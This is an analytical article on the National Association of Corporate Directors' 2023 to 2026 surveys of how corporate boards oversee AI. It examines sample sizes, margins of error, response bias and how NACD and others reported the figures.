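# NACD's surveys of how corporate boards oversee artificial intelligence, 2023 to 2026

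## How NACD's board survey is carried out and who answers it

The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) is a US membership organization for people who sit on company boards. Each year it asks members how their boards work. The Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey (the Public company survey) goes to board members of companies listed on a stock exchange, and the Private company survey covers unlisted companies. The 2023 Public company survey included questions about artificial intelligence (AI). NACD has asked about AI again since then, sometimes directly and sometimes as part of a wider topic such as technology or the workforce.

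NACD reports a membership of over 24,000 individuals and more than 1,750 boards. It also trains and certifies directors and publishes guidance for them. The survey supports that work, since members use the figures to compare their own board with others, and the reports pair the results with advice on what boards should do next. NACD therefore both measures board practice and sells help in improving it. This is a reason to consider the percentages separately from the advice, though it does not make them wrong.

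### Boards, committees and charters

In Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* places a corporation's business and affairs under the direction of its board. Executives, whom the surveys call management, do the daily work and report to the board. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that publishes principles of corporate governance, describes the board's role as guiding strategy, monitoring managers' performance and overseeing risk management. With AI, management would normally choose and run the systems, and the board would ask what they are for, what could go wrong and who is responsible.

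Most directors of listed companies come from outside the company. According to the law firm Weil's summary of stock exchange rules, *PCAG Chart of Board Requirements* (2023), the New York Stock Exchange considers a director independent if the board judges that the director has no material relationship with the company. The test also covers indirect ties, such as those through a firm that does business with the company.

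A board can act as a whole, which the surveys call the full board, or delegate an area to a committee of its members. Delaware law lets the board give a committee nearly all of the board's powers, but not the power to change the bylaws or approve matters that require a shareholder vote. Stock exchange rules generally require listed companies to have an audit committee and a compensation committee, both independent, and a nominating committee, although Nasdaq also allows a majority of the independent directors to handle nominations. Risk and technology committees are optional under these rules.

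It is not always obvious which part of this structure should oversee a new subject. In the 2023 survey, 44 percent of respondents placed most cybersecurity oversight with the audit committee, 38 percent with the full board and 9 percent with a risk committee. When a committee does take on a subject, its charter is the place to record it. NACD's *Nominating and Governance Committee Charter Tool* defines a charter as the document that describes a committee's role, structure, responsibilities, membership requirements and scope of authority. A change to a charter is more definite evidence of oversight than a discussion because it puts the assignment in writing.

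### The questionnaire

The 2023 report describes the method most fully. NACD (2023) drew its sample from its own member database, emailed invitations to "directors and others who serve on boards," and kept an electronic questionnaire open from April 3 to May 3, 2023. Many directors sit on several boards, so NACD told each respondent to answer for only one.

Each response is thus one person's description of a board. NACD does not mention checking whether two people answered about the same company, or comparing the answers with company records. A percentage "of boards" in a report is strictly the percentage of respondents who described their board that way.

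NACD calculated each percentage from the number of people who answered that question, shown as n beside the result. It gives the example that if only 100 of the 328 respondents answer a question and 75 of them choose "yes", the result appears as 75 percent. People skip questions or stop partway, so a result can be based on far fewer answers than the full sample. In 2023, all 328 gave their role, 320 answered the question about who oversees cybersecurity, and 254 answered the one on human capital practices (how boards oversee the workforce). One of the AI questions had only 176 answers.

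Many questions also let respondents tick every item that applied, so the percentages for those questions add up to more than 100. An unticked item counts as a "no", even if a hurried respondent skipped it.

### Who answers

The number of respondents has fallen in every edition since 2023, when NACD had 328. *Succession Planning, Emerging Technologies Top of Mind for Public Company Directors*, an article in NACD's members' magazine, gives 247 for 2024 and dates the fieldwork to May 1 to 28. NACD (2025) announced "more than 200" for 2025. Morrison (2025), in *Public Company Directors Speak!*, a summary for the Society for Corporate Governance, gives the exact number as 201 and says the survey took place in spring. NACD (2026) reports 192. A 2019 NACD press release, *Business Model Disruptions Slowing Global Economy Top List of Corporate Directors Concerns*, reports more than 500 directors for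 that year's public company survey, which had a slightly different name. This suggests the decline began before 2023.

The respondents and their companies also changed. The table compares the 2023 and 2026 samples, combining some of NACD's finer categories so that the two years match.

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 328 | 192 |
| Independent directors | 87% | 92% |
| Market value of $10 billion or more | 22% | 33% |
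| Market value of $2 billion to $10 billion | 38% | 36% |
| Market value of $300 million to $2 billion | 26% | 23% |
| Market value under $300 million | 14% | 9% |
| Annual revenue of $1 billion or more | 58% | 70% |
| Financial companies | 23% | 19% |
| Information technology and communications | 18% | 9% |
| Industrial companies | 12% | 16% |
| Materials companies | 11% | 8% |
| Utilities | 3% | 9% |
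| Consumer staples companies | 4% | 9% |

Most respondents in both the 2023 and 2026 samples were independent directors. About one in ten respondents in 2023 was a general counsel, corporate secretary or other executive, although the report calls them all "public company directors". In 2026, those groups made up 4 percent of respondents. NACD's 2026 wording, people who "serve on or support" public company boards, describes both samples more accurately.

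The companies in the later sample are larger. Rising share prices may explain some of the difference, since they would lift more companies above the fixed $10 billion line, but the share of companies with at least $1 billion in revenue also rose. The 2026 profile is less complete, because only 159 or 160 of the 192 respondents gave their company's size and sector, while nearly everyone did in 2023.

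The share of technology companies halved between 2023 and 2026. NACD listed information technology and telecommunications separately in 2023 but used a combined "IT/Communication Services" group in 2026. The table adds the two 2023 groups together, and the 2026 group is, if anything, broader, so the change in categories is unlikely to explain the drop.

A shift like this can change a survey result even if no board changes what it does. Suppose technology companies answer "yes" to a question 30 points more often than other companies. If their share of the sample fell from 18 to 9 percent, the overall "yes" figure would fall by almost 3 points. NACD does not describe any weighting, which would adjust the results to match the mix of companies in a known population. The effects on AI results may be opposite if technology companies take up AI sooner and large companies have more staff and committee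 time to give it.

It is harder to establish how closely the sample resembles listed companies in general, but comparing board committees provides a partial check. In 2023, 18 percent of respondents said their board had a risk committee and 12 percent said it had a technology committee. NACD's *2024 Inside the Public Company Boardroom* (2024) used company filings to count the same committees across the Russell 3000, an index of about 3,000 US companies, and found that roughly 9 percent had a risk committee and no more than 7 percent had a technology committee. Naming explains some of the gap, because the filings count treated a joint "audit and risk" committee as an audit committee, while a survey respondent might tick both boxes. That explanation works less well for technology committees, so the survey probably reached boards with more elaborate committee structures than the average listed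 company.

### How precise the percentages are

Even a perfectly drawn sample differs from the population by chance. Pollsters express that sampling error as a margin on either side of the result:

1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

Here p is the share giving a particular answer, as a decimal, and n is the number who answered. The product p(1−p) measures how mixed the answers are and is largest when they split evenly. Dividing it by n and taking the square root gives the typical distance between the sample's percentage and the true one. Multiplying by 1.96 widens that distance into a range that would contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples.

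If a survey question had 150 answers and a result of 50 percent, the margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.25/150), or about 8 points either way, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 58 percent. With 65 answers, the margin would be about 12 points. These sample sizes are close to those in NACD's main AI table for 2025, which had 146 answers in the Public company survey and 65 in the Private company survey. Margins are narrower for results far from 50 percent, so a 10 percent result with 150 answers would have a margin of about 5 points.

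A comparison between two years has an even larger margin of error, because both figures are uncertain. If 260 people answer a question in one edition and 150 in another, and both results are near 50 percent, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 percentage points. A rise from 45 to 52 percent between two such editions could be due to chance alone.

These calculations assume that respondents are a random sample, but NACD's members chose whether to answer. Suppose the survey goes to 1,000 members, half of whom sit on boards that discuss a certain subject. Those members find the questionnaire more interesting, so 30 percent of them reply, compared with 15 percent of the rest. NACD would receive 150 replies from the first group and 75 from the second, and would report that 67 percent of boards discuss the subject, when the true figure is 50 percent. The formula would give a margin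 of error of 6 points for a result that is off by 17. Surveying ten times as many members would not reduce that error if they replied at the same rates, but it would shrink the margin to 2 points, making the wrong result look more precise.

The published material is not enough to establish the size of this effect, or even its direction. The 2023 report gives neither the number of invitations nor a response rate. Dividing respondents by total membership would not give the rate, because NACD's members include people on private company boards who had no reason to take the public company questionnaire. NACD's *Boards Prioritize Strategic Execution, Technology and People Heading into 2026* (2025) describes a different annual survey of more than 24,000 members, and NACD's *Governance Outlook* shows 333 answers to one of that survey's questions, which suggests a response rate of about 1.4 percent.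 Even if the rate for the public company survey is several times higher, the great majority of those invited do not respond.

Selection also occurs earlier, when directors choose whether to join NACD. Those who join a body devoted to board education may well be more attentive to new subjects than those who do not. If this bias were constant, it would partly cancel out in comparisons between years, making large changes between editions somewhat more reliable than the level in any one edition. This requires similar people to reply each time, and the 2023 and 2026 respondent profiles suggest that the mix changed slightly.

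### What each edition covered, and how much of it is public

NACD picks new topics to examine closely each year, so a subject can have its own chapter in one edition and be only an item under another topic in the next.

| Edition | Main topics | Open to non-members |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI; environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues; climate risk; human capital; board culture | The full report, with question wording and n |
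| 2024 | Technology oversight; board reporting; succession of board leaders; succession of the chief executive | A magazine article and the opening findings on technology |
| 2025 | Relations between board and chief executive; AI; cybersecurity; supply chains | A press release, the opening of the AI analysis and a table of AI oversight practices |
| 2026 | Strategy execution; risk; human capital | The profile of respondents and short takeaways on each topic |

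The 2023 edition is the only one the public can read in full, in a copy on the website of New Zealand's Institute of Directors. For 2024, NACD (2024) lists the four topics publicly but restricts the report to members. NACD's *Board Leadership Succession Planning* (2024) refers readers to a separate "Data Pack" for some of the detail. In 2025, NACD again restricted the complete data to members, but the AI table and its counterpart from the Private company survey are public, and Morrison's summary gives the number of respondents for each of the four topics.

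The 2026 edition has no separate AI topic. NACD's *Survey Analysis* (2026) on human capital, dated July 31, shows non-members three takeaways and restricts the rest to members, and the companion pages on risk and strategy execution do the same. Non-members can therefore read some of NACD's conclusions for 2024 and 2026, but they can't see the exact questions or how many people answered them.

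## The 2023 and 2024 surveys: first questions on AI, then on technology

The 2023 Public company survey had four questions about AI, which members answered about five months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. NACD did not define AI in the questions, so some respondents may have been thinking of chatbots, and others of the forecasting or fraud-detection software their companies had used for years.

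| What NACD asked | Answers | n |
|---|---|---|
| "Does the topic of artificial intelligence feature regularly in board conversations?" | Yes 28%, no 68%, not sure 4% | 263 |
| How far will "increased adoption" of AI technologies affect your business? | Great extent 26%, moderate 44%, slight 25%, not at all 5% | 260 |
| "How proficient is your management team with artificial intelligence?" | Extremely 3%, very 7%, moderately 35%, slightly 41%, not at all 14% | 254 |
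| Which group has "the majority of tasks connected to the oversight of artificial intelligence"? | Full board 70%, technology committee 11%, audit committee 8%, risk committee 5%, other 6% | 176 |

NACD did not define "regularly", so a director whose board heard about AI twice a year could fairly have answered either way. With 263 answers, the 28 percent figure has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. It is the earliest figure to compare with NACD's 2025 finding that 62 percent of boards set aside agenda time for AI.

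None of the four questions covered directors' own knowledge of AI. Answers to the proficiency question reflect directors' impressions of the executives, and a director who knows little about AI may misjudge how proficient the executives are.

### The 95 percent headline

NACD opened its key findings by reporting that 95 percent of directors believed AI would affect their businesses. That figure includes the quarter of respondents who expected only a "slight" effect, while 70 percent expected a "moderate" or "great" one.

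The wording also made a high total likely. NACD asked how much AI would affect the business, without specifying a date or whether the effect would be good or bad. A director who expected slightly cheaper customer service in ten years would count toward the 95 percent, as would one who expected the company's main product to become obsolete. NACD's *Director Essentials*, a guide for board members, later repeated the figure as an effect "in the next year", though the question set no time limit.

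In its press release on the survey, NACD (2023) compared the 95 percent with the 10 percent who considered their management team very or extremely proficient. It concluded that most directors "see a gap" between the opportunities of AI and the expertise to use them. NACD inferred this gap from two separate questions rather than asking about it directly, and it counted the answers differently. The 95 percent includes every answer except the lowest, while the 10 percent includes only the top two of five.

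Seventy percent of respondents expected at least a moderate effect on the business, and 44 percent thought management was at least moderately proficient. Measured this way, the gap is about 26 points rather than 85. Even this comparison is rough, because the two scales have different numbers of steps.

The private company survey of the same year gave similar results. NACD (2023) reported that 93 percent of its 218 respondents expected AI to affect the business, 23 percent said it featured regularly in board conversations, and fewer than 7 percent rated management very or extremely proficient. All three figures are slightly lower than those for public companies. The largest difference, 5 points on regular discussion, has a margin of error of about 8 points even if all 218 answered the question, so it does not show that public companies were ahead.

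### Who oversaw AI in 2023

Of the four results, the 70 percent for the full board is based on the fewest answers, though it looks the clearest. NACD asked the same question about four other subjects, and at least 313 people replied each time. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Subject | n | Full board | Most-named committee | All answers other than full board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
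| AI | 176 | 123 (70%) | Technology, 20 (11%) | 53 |
| Cybersecurity | 320 | 120 (38%) | Audit, 141 (44%) | 200 |
| Environmental, social and governance issues | 316 | 132 (42%) | Nominating and governance, 122 (39%) | 184 |
| Diversity, equity and inclusion | 313 | 129 (41%) | Compensation, 88 (28%) | 184 |
| Human capital | 315 | 99 (31%) | Compensation, 177 (56%) | 216 |

The percentage of respondents who placed AI with the full board was far higher than for the other subjects, but the number was about the same as for cybersecurity (123 and 120). The percentages differ because only 53 people named a committee or some other group for AI, compared with 200 for cybersecurity. Roughly 140 people who answered about the other subjects gave no answer about AI.

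At least 78 people who skipped this question did rate management's proficiency with AI, so fatigue doesn't explain the missing answers well. NACD may have shown the question only to some respondents, though it doesn't say so. The published answers also don't include "no one" or "not sure", so a director whose board had never assigned AI to anyone had to choose "full board" or "other", or leave the question blank.

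If all the missing respondents sat on boards with no overseer for AI, the full board's share would fall from 70 percent to about 39 percent. If they all sat on boards where the full board oversaw AI, it would rise to about 83 percent. The first case is probably nearer the truth, since a director who knew that the full board was in charge could easily have chosen that answer. Heavren (2023) presented the results in NACD's magazine, in *Top Concerns for Public Company Directors*, and described the 70 percent as a share "of survey respondents". As a share of all 328 respondents, the figure is 38 percent.

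Another survey from mid-2023 offered the missing options. For Deloitte and the Society for Corporate Governance's *Future of Tech* (2023), mainly company secretaries and in-house lawyers answered on behalf of 97 listed companies, and 75 of them said where primary oversight of AI lay:

| Where primary oversight lay | Share (n=75) |
|---|---|
| Neither the board nor a committee had express responsibility | 29% |
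| Board not yet discussing AI | 19% |
| Audit committee | 16% |
| Don't know or not applicable | 12% |
| Full board only | 8% |
| Risk committee | 7% |
| Technology committee | 5% |
| Other | 4% |

The first two rows add up to 48 percent, close to the 44 percent or so who apparently left NACD's question blank. The match may be a coincidence, but it fits the idea that many of the blanks meant "nobody". Cooper, Lamm and Morrison (2023), in *Board Practices*, found that 25 percent of companies worth over $10 billion had given no one express responsibility, compared with 38 percent of mid-size companies. NACD knew the overall result, since its *2024 Governance Outlook* reprinted the 29 percent.

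The difference between the two surveys remains large even without the boards that had not assigned oversight. Of the 30 company secretaries and lawyers who named an overseer, 12 chose the audit committee and only 6, or 20 percent, chose the full board, compared with 70 percent in the other survey. The samples are small, however.

More likely, the two groups understood the question differently. Under Delaware law, a board keeps any responsibility it has not delegated, so a director can truthfully answer "the full board" even if nobody has ever discussed the matter. The same company's secretary, who often drafts the agendas and committee charters, could look for an express assignment and find none. Deloitte's *Artificial intelligence (AI) revisited* (2025) repeated the question and drew 60 answers, of which 20 percent chose the full board and 23 percent still reported that no one had express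 responsibility.

Company filings from the period show even fewer formal assignments. Mishra's *AI Governance Appears on Corporate Radar* describes a review of S&P 500 companies' proxy statements, the documents sent to shareholders before a vote, from September 2022 to September 2023. Only 1.6 percent of the companies explicitly disclosed that the board or a committee oversaw AI. Companies had no specific duty to disclose this, so the true share was probably higher.

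### Importance, or no assigned owner?

Leaving AI with the full board is defensible. AI may change what a company sells, whom it employs and which rivals it faces, which makes it a matter of strategy and so the responsibility of all the directors. An audit committee busy with financial reporting might treat AI mainly as a compliance risk. In 2023, few people could say which part of a business AI would affect most, so it was also reasonable to wait before choosing a committee.

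If importance were the main reason, though, these boards should have been discussing AI regularly. Only 73 respondents said that AI featured regularly in board conversations, while 123 said the full board had most of the oversight tasks. Even if all 73 were among the 123, that leaves at least 50, or four in ten, who did not say that their board discussed AI regularly.

Boards discussed cybersecurity much more regularly than AI. Around 60 percent of respondents said their board discussed cybersecurity in any given quarter, and 1 percent said it never did. NACD also asked which executives reported to the board on cybersecurity. About half of respondents named the chief information officer, and about half named the chief information security officer. NACD did not ask who reported on AI, so the survey cannot distinguish full boards that had a responsible executive and regular reports on AI from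 boards that had not dealt with the subject.

Forty respondents said their board had a technology committee, and 20 said that such a committee did most of the board's work on AI. Nearly every board had an audit committee, but only 14 respondents said that it had this role. Boards with an obvious committee for AI seem to have often used it, while most of the others left the subject with the full board. For a large part of the 70 percent, the full board probably oversaw AI by default.

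### The 2024 questions on technology

In the published part of the 2024 survey, NACD asked about technology in general, and in places about "transformative technologies", without repeating the four AI questions. NACD reported that 66 percent of public company respondents discussed technology items at every board meeting.

The 2024 figure does not show a rise from the 28 percent who discussed AI regularly in 2023, because it covers technology in general. A quarterly report on cyberattacks or a new accounting system would count as a technology item, so a board could have discussed technology at every meeting in 2024 without mentioning AI. Cybersecurity was the subject directors most often prioritized in technology discussions with management, at 84 percent.

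NACD also asked directors how confident they were that their fellow board members understood what transformative technologies meant for the company's growth strategy. Overall, 28 percent were very or extremely confident in their colleagues' understanding, while 40 percent, according to NACD, were that confident in their own. If the respondents were typical board members, the two figures should be about the same. Either directors overrate themselves or underrate their colleagues, or those who answer NACD's surveys know more about technology than those who do not.

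Respondents were more confident in their fellow directors when their boards discussed technology more often. Among those whose boards discussed it at every meeting, 34 percent were very or extremely confident, compared with 10 percent of those whose boards discussed it once a year or less. NACD said frequent discussion "seems to pay off".

This is a correlation, and the cause could run the other way, since directors who understand technology are likely to ask for more time on it. A third factor, such as the company's industry, could also produce both. For example, say 90 of 100 technology companies discuss technology at every meeting, and 50 of 100 other companies do. Say also that half of the respondents at the technology companies are confident in their colleagues, and a tenth of those at the others, however often the board discusses technology. Then 50 of the 140 respondents whose boards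 discuss technology at every meeting would be confident (36 percent), compared with 10 of the remaining 60 (17 percent), even though discussion had no effect on confidence.

Each director also gave both answers, so one who is pleased with the board may overstate both how often it discusses technology and how well colleagues understand it. Regular presentations from management could also leave directors feeling better informed than they are.

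The number of respondents behind the 10 percent is not public. If it was 30, then 3 of them were confident, and the 24-point difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about 13 points, so the association would probably hold. If it was 10, the result would depend on one person. To test whether discussion builds understanding, researchers would need to follow the same boards as they changed their agendas, and preferably measure what directors know. The 34 percent is also modest, since about two-thirds of respondents whose boards discussed technology at every meeting did not have high confidence in their colleagues.

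Fifty-one percent of respondents said the board and management were strongly aligned on the direction of technology strategy, and 34 percent said the same about the company's vulnerability to transformative technologies (NACD, 2024). NACD's magazine described a "disconnect" between boards and management, but "partial agreement" would be more accurate, since the figures it cited were for those "somewhat aligned" on how fast to pursue new opportunities (52 percent) and on appetite for risk (57 percent).

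NACD used one result from its 2024 private company survey to describe oversight of both technology and AI. It reported that about a third of private company directors saw a lack of technology expertise in the boardroom as a major barrier to overseeing technology, and that 39 percent were only slightly confident, or not confident at all, in their fellow directors' understanding. NACD's *Private Company Boards Need Additional Information and Time to Enable Strategic Discussion*, a magazine article on the same survey, presented the expertise figure as evidence of barriers to overseeing AI. The article also listed a lack of metrics for "AI's impact on performance", at 34 percent.

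In October 2024, NACD's 24-member Blue Ribbon Commission published *Technology Leadership in the Boardroom*, which made ten recommendations on technology oversight. In it, Kenny and Denzel describe the problem in the metrics answer as a lack of metrics on the impact of technology. They advise boards to keep technology strategy with all the directors but give each standing committee its own share of the oversight. In the pooled 2024 public and private survey results they cite, only 12 percent of respondents said their board had given itself clearly defined roles in technology oversight during the previous 12 months.

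## The 2025 survey: what boards had done about AI

NACD asked about AI again in its 2025 public company survey. Members responded between May 8 and June 2, according to *CEOs Increasingly Under the Board's Microscope* (2025), an article in Associations Now, a magazine for people who run associations. NACD has published the answers to four AI questions. The most detailed was "Which of the following activities relating to AI oversight has your board performed?", and respondents could select all that applied from a list of 13 items.

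NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* lists the items from most to least common. They fall roughly into discussing AI, learning about it, and formally changing how the board or company works. The last column gives the number of respondents, calculated from the published percentages.

| Kind | Activity | Share (n=146) | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking | Set aside agenda time for the full board to discuss AI | 62% | 91 |
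| Talking | Set aside agenda time in committee meetings | 49% | 72 |
| Finding out | Asked management how AI could affect future workforce needs | 53% | 77 |
| Finding out | Requested updates on data governance practices | 53% | 77 |
| Finding out | Assessed risks associated with AI | 49% | 72 |
| Finding out | Conducted an audit of where the company uses AI | 23% | 33 |
| Formal change | Adopted an AI governance framework | 36% | 53 |
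| Formal change | Added AI oversight to committee charters | 27% | 40 |
| Formal change | Reevaluated corporate strategy to take account of AI | 23% | 33 |
| Formal change | Established an AI education plan for directors | 18% | 26 |
| Formal change | Approved an annual budget for AI projects | 9% | 13 |
| Formal change | Established metrics for management reporting | 6% | 9 |
| Formal change | Established a dedicated technology committee to oversee AI | 6% | 9 |

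The average share is 56 percent for the talking items, 44 percent for finding out and 18 percent for formal change. Some items could fit in a different group; reevaluating strategy, for instance, might mean one discussion at an annual retreat. Moving it to the "finding out" group would lower that group's average to 40 percent and the formal change average to 17 percent, but the pattern would stay the same.

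The shares also fall within each group as the work gets harder. A board can ask about the workforce in a single meeting, but an audit of AI use requires someone to search the whole company, including for tools that employees adopted without approval. A framework is the most common formal change, perhaps because a board can adopt one that management has written. NACD did not define "framework", and some respondents may have counted a company policy that the board never voted on.

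The wording of the last item may make technology committees look rarer than they are. A board that assigned AI to an existing technology committee could reasonably leave "established" unticked, so the number of respondents who ticked it, nine, doesn't show how many boards have such a committee overseeing AI.

### How much the 62 percent covers

The full-board item sets no minimum frequency or time period, so one discussion two years earlier would count. NACD nevertheless described AI in its press release as "now a routine topic" for over 60 percent of boards. Deloitte's *Board Practices Quarterly* (2025), the survey answered mainly by company secretaries and in-house lawyers, did ask about frequency. Of 56 respondents, 59 percent said AI was on the board's or a committee's agenda on an ad hoc or as-needed basis. Many of NACD's 91 respondents may also have been counting ad hoc discussions.

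As in 2023, missing answers are a problem. The published list of activities has no "none of these" option, so NACD may have treated respondents whose boards had done nothing as having skipped the question. Of the survey's 201 respondents, 163 answered a question about AI challenges that included "none of the above" as an option. At least 17 of those 163 gave no answer on activities. If their boards had done none of the 13 listed activities, counting them would lower the share of boards that set aside full-board time from 62 percent to 56 percent.

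Some of the 17 may have skipped the question because its list was long. The same problem could be larger in the private company survey, where 84 people answered the challenges question but only 65 answered the activities question. The share reporting full-board time in that survey, also 62 percent, would fall to 48 percent if the missing 19 had nothing to report.

### Challenges, barriers and what oversight needs

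The other three questions asked about challenges in adopting AI, barriers to adopting it, and critical factors for effective oversight. Respondents could select several challenges but only one barrier and one critical factor.

| Question and answer | Public companies | Private companies |
|---|---|---|
| **Challenges the board has met in the company's adoption of AI** | **n=163** | **n=84** |
| Adopting appropriate IT or data management practices | 52% | 50% |
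| Selecting the AI tools with the best return | 47% | 48% |
| Assessing cybersecurity consequences | 44% | 40% |
| Properly deploying capital | 21% | 24% |
| Adapting to AI regulations | 13% | 14% |
| Costs of retraining the workforce | 10% | 7% |
| Other | 6% | 1% |
| None of the above | 17% | 21% |
| **Biggest barrier to adopting AI** | **n=156** | **n=81** |
| Uncertain return or improvement | 31% | 35% |
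| Unclear metrics for tracking success | 16% | 7% |
| Change management | 13% | 15% |
| Insufficient talent to lead adoption | 12% | 16% |
| Regulatory concerns | 7% | 10% |
| Inadequate workforce training | 6% | 5% |
| Cost | 4% | 4% |
| Complexity of tools or procurement | 2% | 1% |
| Misaligned organizational structure | 1% | 2% |
| Other | 8% | 5% |
| **Most critical factor for effective board oversight of AI** | **n=163** | **n=84** |
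| Director education and expertise | 26% | 27% |
| Appropriate information and metrics | 25% | 17% |
| Management with AI focus and expertise | 25% | 25% |
| Enough agenda time | 17% | 20% |
| Open and candid board culture | 7% | 11% |

Directors of public companies worried more about the return on AI than about its cost. Only 4 percent chose cost as the biggest barrier, while 47 percent chose either an uncertain return or the lack of clear metrics for success. The companies of the 17 percent who reported none of the listed challenges may have adopted AI smoothly or hardly adopted it at all.

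Director education and expertise narrowly came first among the critical factors. Forty-three respondents from public companies chose it, 41 chose information and metrics, and 40 chose management's expertise, so the order could have changed if two people had answered differently.

This question was about what matters most for oversight, so the answers don't measure how much directors know. Directors might have chosen education because it had worked on their own well-informed board, or because their board was poorly informed and lacked it. Those who chose management's expertise might have thought that directors already knew enough, or that they could never learn enough.

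The closest published measure of learning is the education plan, which 26 respondents said their board had established. A plan does not show that anyone attended a course, and directors can study without a plan. In Deloitte's survey, 17 percent of 59 respondents said their company educated its board about AI in-house, 14 percent said an outside provider educated the board, and 15 percent said the company encouraged directors to attend external programs. Respondents could choose more than one answer, so the total share with any board education is unclear, but each figure is close to NACD's 18 percent.

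### Were private companies different?

Up to 116 people described their companies in NACD's *2025 Private Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025), so little more than half answered the activities question. The table compares their answers with those for public companies, and its last column combines the two groups.

| Activity | Public (n=146) | Private (n=65) | Pooled (n=211) |
|---|---|---|---|
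| Full-board agenda time | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Asked about workforce needs | 53% | 62% | 55% |
| Data governance updates | 53% | 48% | 51% |
| Committee agenda time | 49% | 38% | 46% |
| Assessed AI risks | 49% | 43% | 47% |
| AI governance framework | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| Committee charters | 27% | 18% | 25% |
| Audit of AI use | 23% | 17% | 21% |
| Reevaluated strategy | 23% | 25% | 23% |
| Director education plan | 18% | 14% | 17% |
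| Annual AI budget | 9% | 17% | 11% |
| Metrics for management reporting | 6% | 15% | 9% |
| Dedicated technology committee | 6% | 11% | 8% |

Public companies appear to be ahead on frameworks, committee time and charters, while private companies appear to be ahead on budgets and metrics. None of these differences is large enough to rely on. The largest, 12 points on frameworks, has a margin of error of about 13 points. The 9-point difference on reporting metrics comes closest to exceeding its margin of error, which is about 10 points.

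Across all four questions, two differences between public and private company respondents exceed their margins of error. Public company respondents were more likely to name unclear metrics as the biggest barrier, by 9 points with a margin of about 8, and to report an "other" challenge, by 5 points with a margin of about 4. But the four questions allow 36 such comparisons, and about two should exceed their margins by chance alone. Private companies may have better metrics, which would fit the answers on both barriers and reporting, but only ten private company respondents reported having metrics and six named unclear metrics as the main barrier.

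### Why two sets of figures circulate

NACD's September 2025 guide for directors, *Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025), gives different percentages for the same activities: 25 percent instead of 27 for charters, 21 instead of 23 for audits of AI use, and 11 instead of 9 for AI budgets. The source line under the guide's chart cites the Public company survey, with n=211.

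That label cannot be right, because NACD (2025) reports only 201 respondents to the entire public company survey. The number equals the 146 public company respondents plus the 65 from private companies, or 211 in total. Pooling the two groups also reproduces the guide's percentages. Thirteen public company boards and 11 private ones had approved an AI budget, which is 24 out of 211, or 11 percent. For charters, the counts were 40 public and 12 private, which is 52 out of 211, or just under 25 percent.

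The guide's chart of barriers to adoption combines the surveys in the same way. Its n of 237 is the sum of 156 public and 81 private company respondents, and combining their answers gives the guide's 32 percent for uncertain return. Its source line gives the name as "Board Practices and Oversight Survey", without the word "Public", so the inclusion of that word in the activities chart's label looks like a mistake.

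Pooling changes no activity's share by more than 4 points, so the general picture stays the same, but it can distort comparisons between years. Comparing the guide's 25 percent for charters with a later figure for public companies alone would show a rise of 2 points even if nothing had changed. The pooled figures also don't describe any real population of companies, since public companies make up 69 percent of the total only because more of their directors answered.

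EqualAI's *AI Governance Playbook for Boards* (2026) uses NACD's public company figures. Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (2026) gives 17 percent for education plans, which could be either the pooled 16.6 percent rounded up or the public company 17.8 percent with the decimal dropped.

The guide also changes the meaning of one survey item. Sandlin and colleagues present the 23 percent as the share of boards that have examined how AI could disrupt their company and where the threat might come from. NACD had asked whether the board had reevaluated corporate strategy to incorporate AI's impact. A board could study the threat carefully, conclude that its strategy was sound, and leave the item unticked.

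### Does governance lag behind attention?

NACD titled its key findings "Board Focus Improves While Governance Practices Lag" (NACD, July 2025). In the press release, NACD said that few boards had built AI into their governance structures, strategy or risk monitoring, and recommended that boards revise committee charters, clarify responsibilities and adopt clear metrics. In a passage of the full report quoted by Associations Now, NACD was more cautious about charters, saying boards could consider "if and how" to revise them.

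In the September guide, Sandlin and colleagues turn this advice into specific tasks. They suggest that the compensation committee examine AI's effects on pay and the workforce, that the audit committee check disclosures, data protection and AI's place in the company's risk management, and that the nominating and governance committee oversee directors' skills and education. Their suggested metrics include the share of AI pilots that reach everyday use, the revenue or savings from AI, and the number of unapproved AI tools found in audits. They also warn against "circular governance", in which managers set the terms of the board's oversight of them.

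The published table shows that at least 53 of the 146 respondents, or 36 percent, reported a formal change by their board, since that many ticked the framework item. The true share could be much higher, because respondents ticked the seven formal items 183 times in total, enough for all 146 boards to have made at least one change. NACD could determine the exact share by counting the respondents who ticked none of the seven, but it has published only the total for each item.

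"Lag" also implies that boards should go on to take the formal steps, but some may not need to. NACD's 2024 commission left technology strategy with the full board and, according to Kenny and Denzel, recommended assigning other technology matters to committees or the full board "as appropriate". It considered a dedicated committee particularly useful during major disruption or a digital transformation. NACD's analysis of the private company results likewise suggests such a committee, "if necessary", for companies that rely heavily on AI. By these standards, it is not a failing that only 6 percent of boards have a new technology committee.

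A decision to keep AI with the full board is a less convincing explanation for why so few charters covered AI. Seventy-two respondents said committees had set aside time for AI, but only 40 said the board had added AI to a charter. So at least 32 boards had given a committee some AI work without putting it in a charter.

However, an existing charter may already be broad enough to cover AI without naming it, for example if it makes the audit committee responsible for risk and cybersecurity. In *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures*, written for the accounting firm EY, Niemann (2025) reviewed the filings of Fortune 100 companies, the largest US companies by revenue. About 40 percent disclosed assigning AI oversight to at least one committee, usually the audit committee. Audit committees were less likely than other committees to have this responsibility in their charters, so a charter that omits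 AI does not mean that no committee oversees it.

The case for a lag is stronger for the information boards receive. A full board needs reliable reports as much as a committee does, yet at least 82 of the 91 boards that had set aside time for AI had established no metrics for management's reporting. At least 39 of the 72 that had assessed AI risks had not conducted an audit of where the company used AI. Management may have given some of them a list that no one called an audit, but Deloitte's results suggest that this was uncommon. Of 50 respondents, 88 percent said their board or a committee regularly received updates on AI strategy, while 18 percent said it received an inventory of the AI in use and 8 percent information on performance, such as progress against financial goals.

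These answers don't measure how well a board oversaw AI. A board might report having metrics because it sees one adoption figure on a slide each year, while a board with no agreed metrics might question management closely every quarter. Even so, a quarter of public company respondents chose information and metrics as the most critical factor in oversight, and only 6 percent said their board had established metrics for management's reports. NACD's data therefore support its advice to adopt metrics better than its advice to revise charters.

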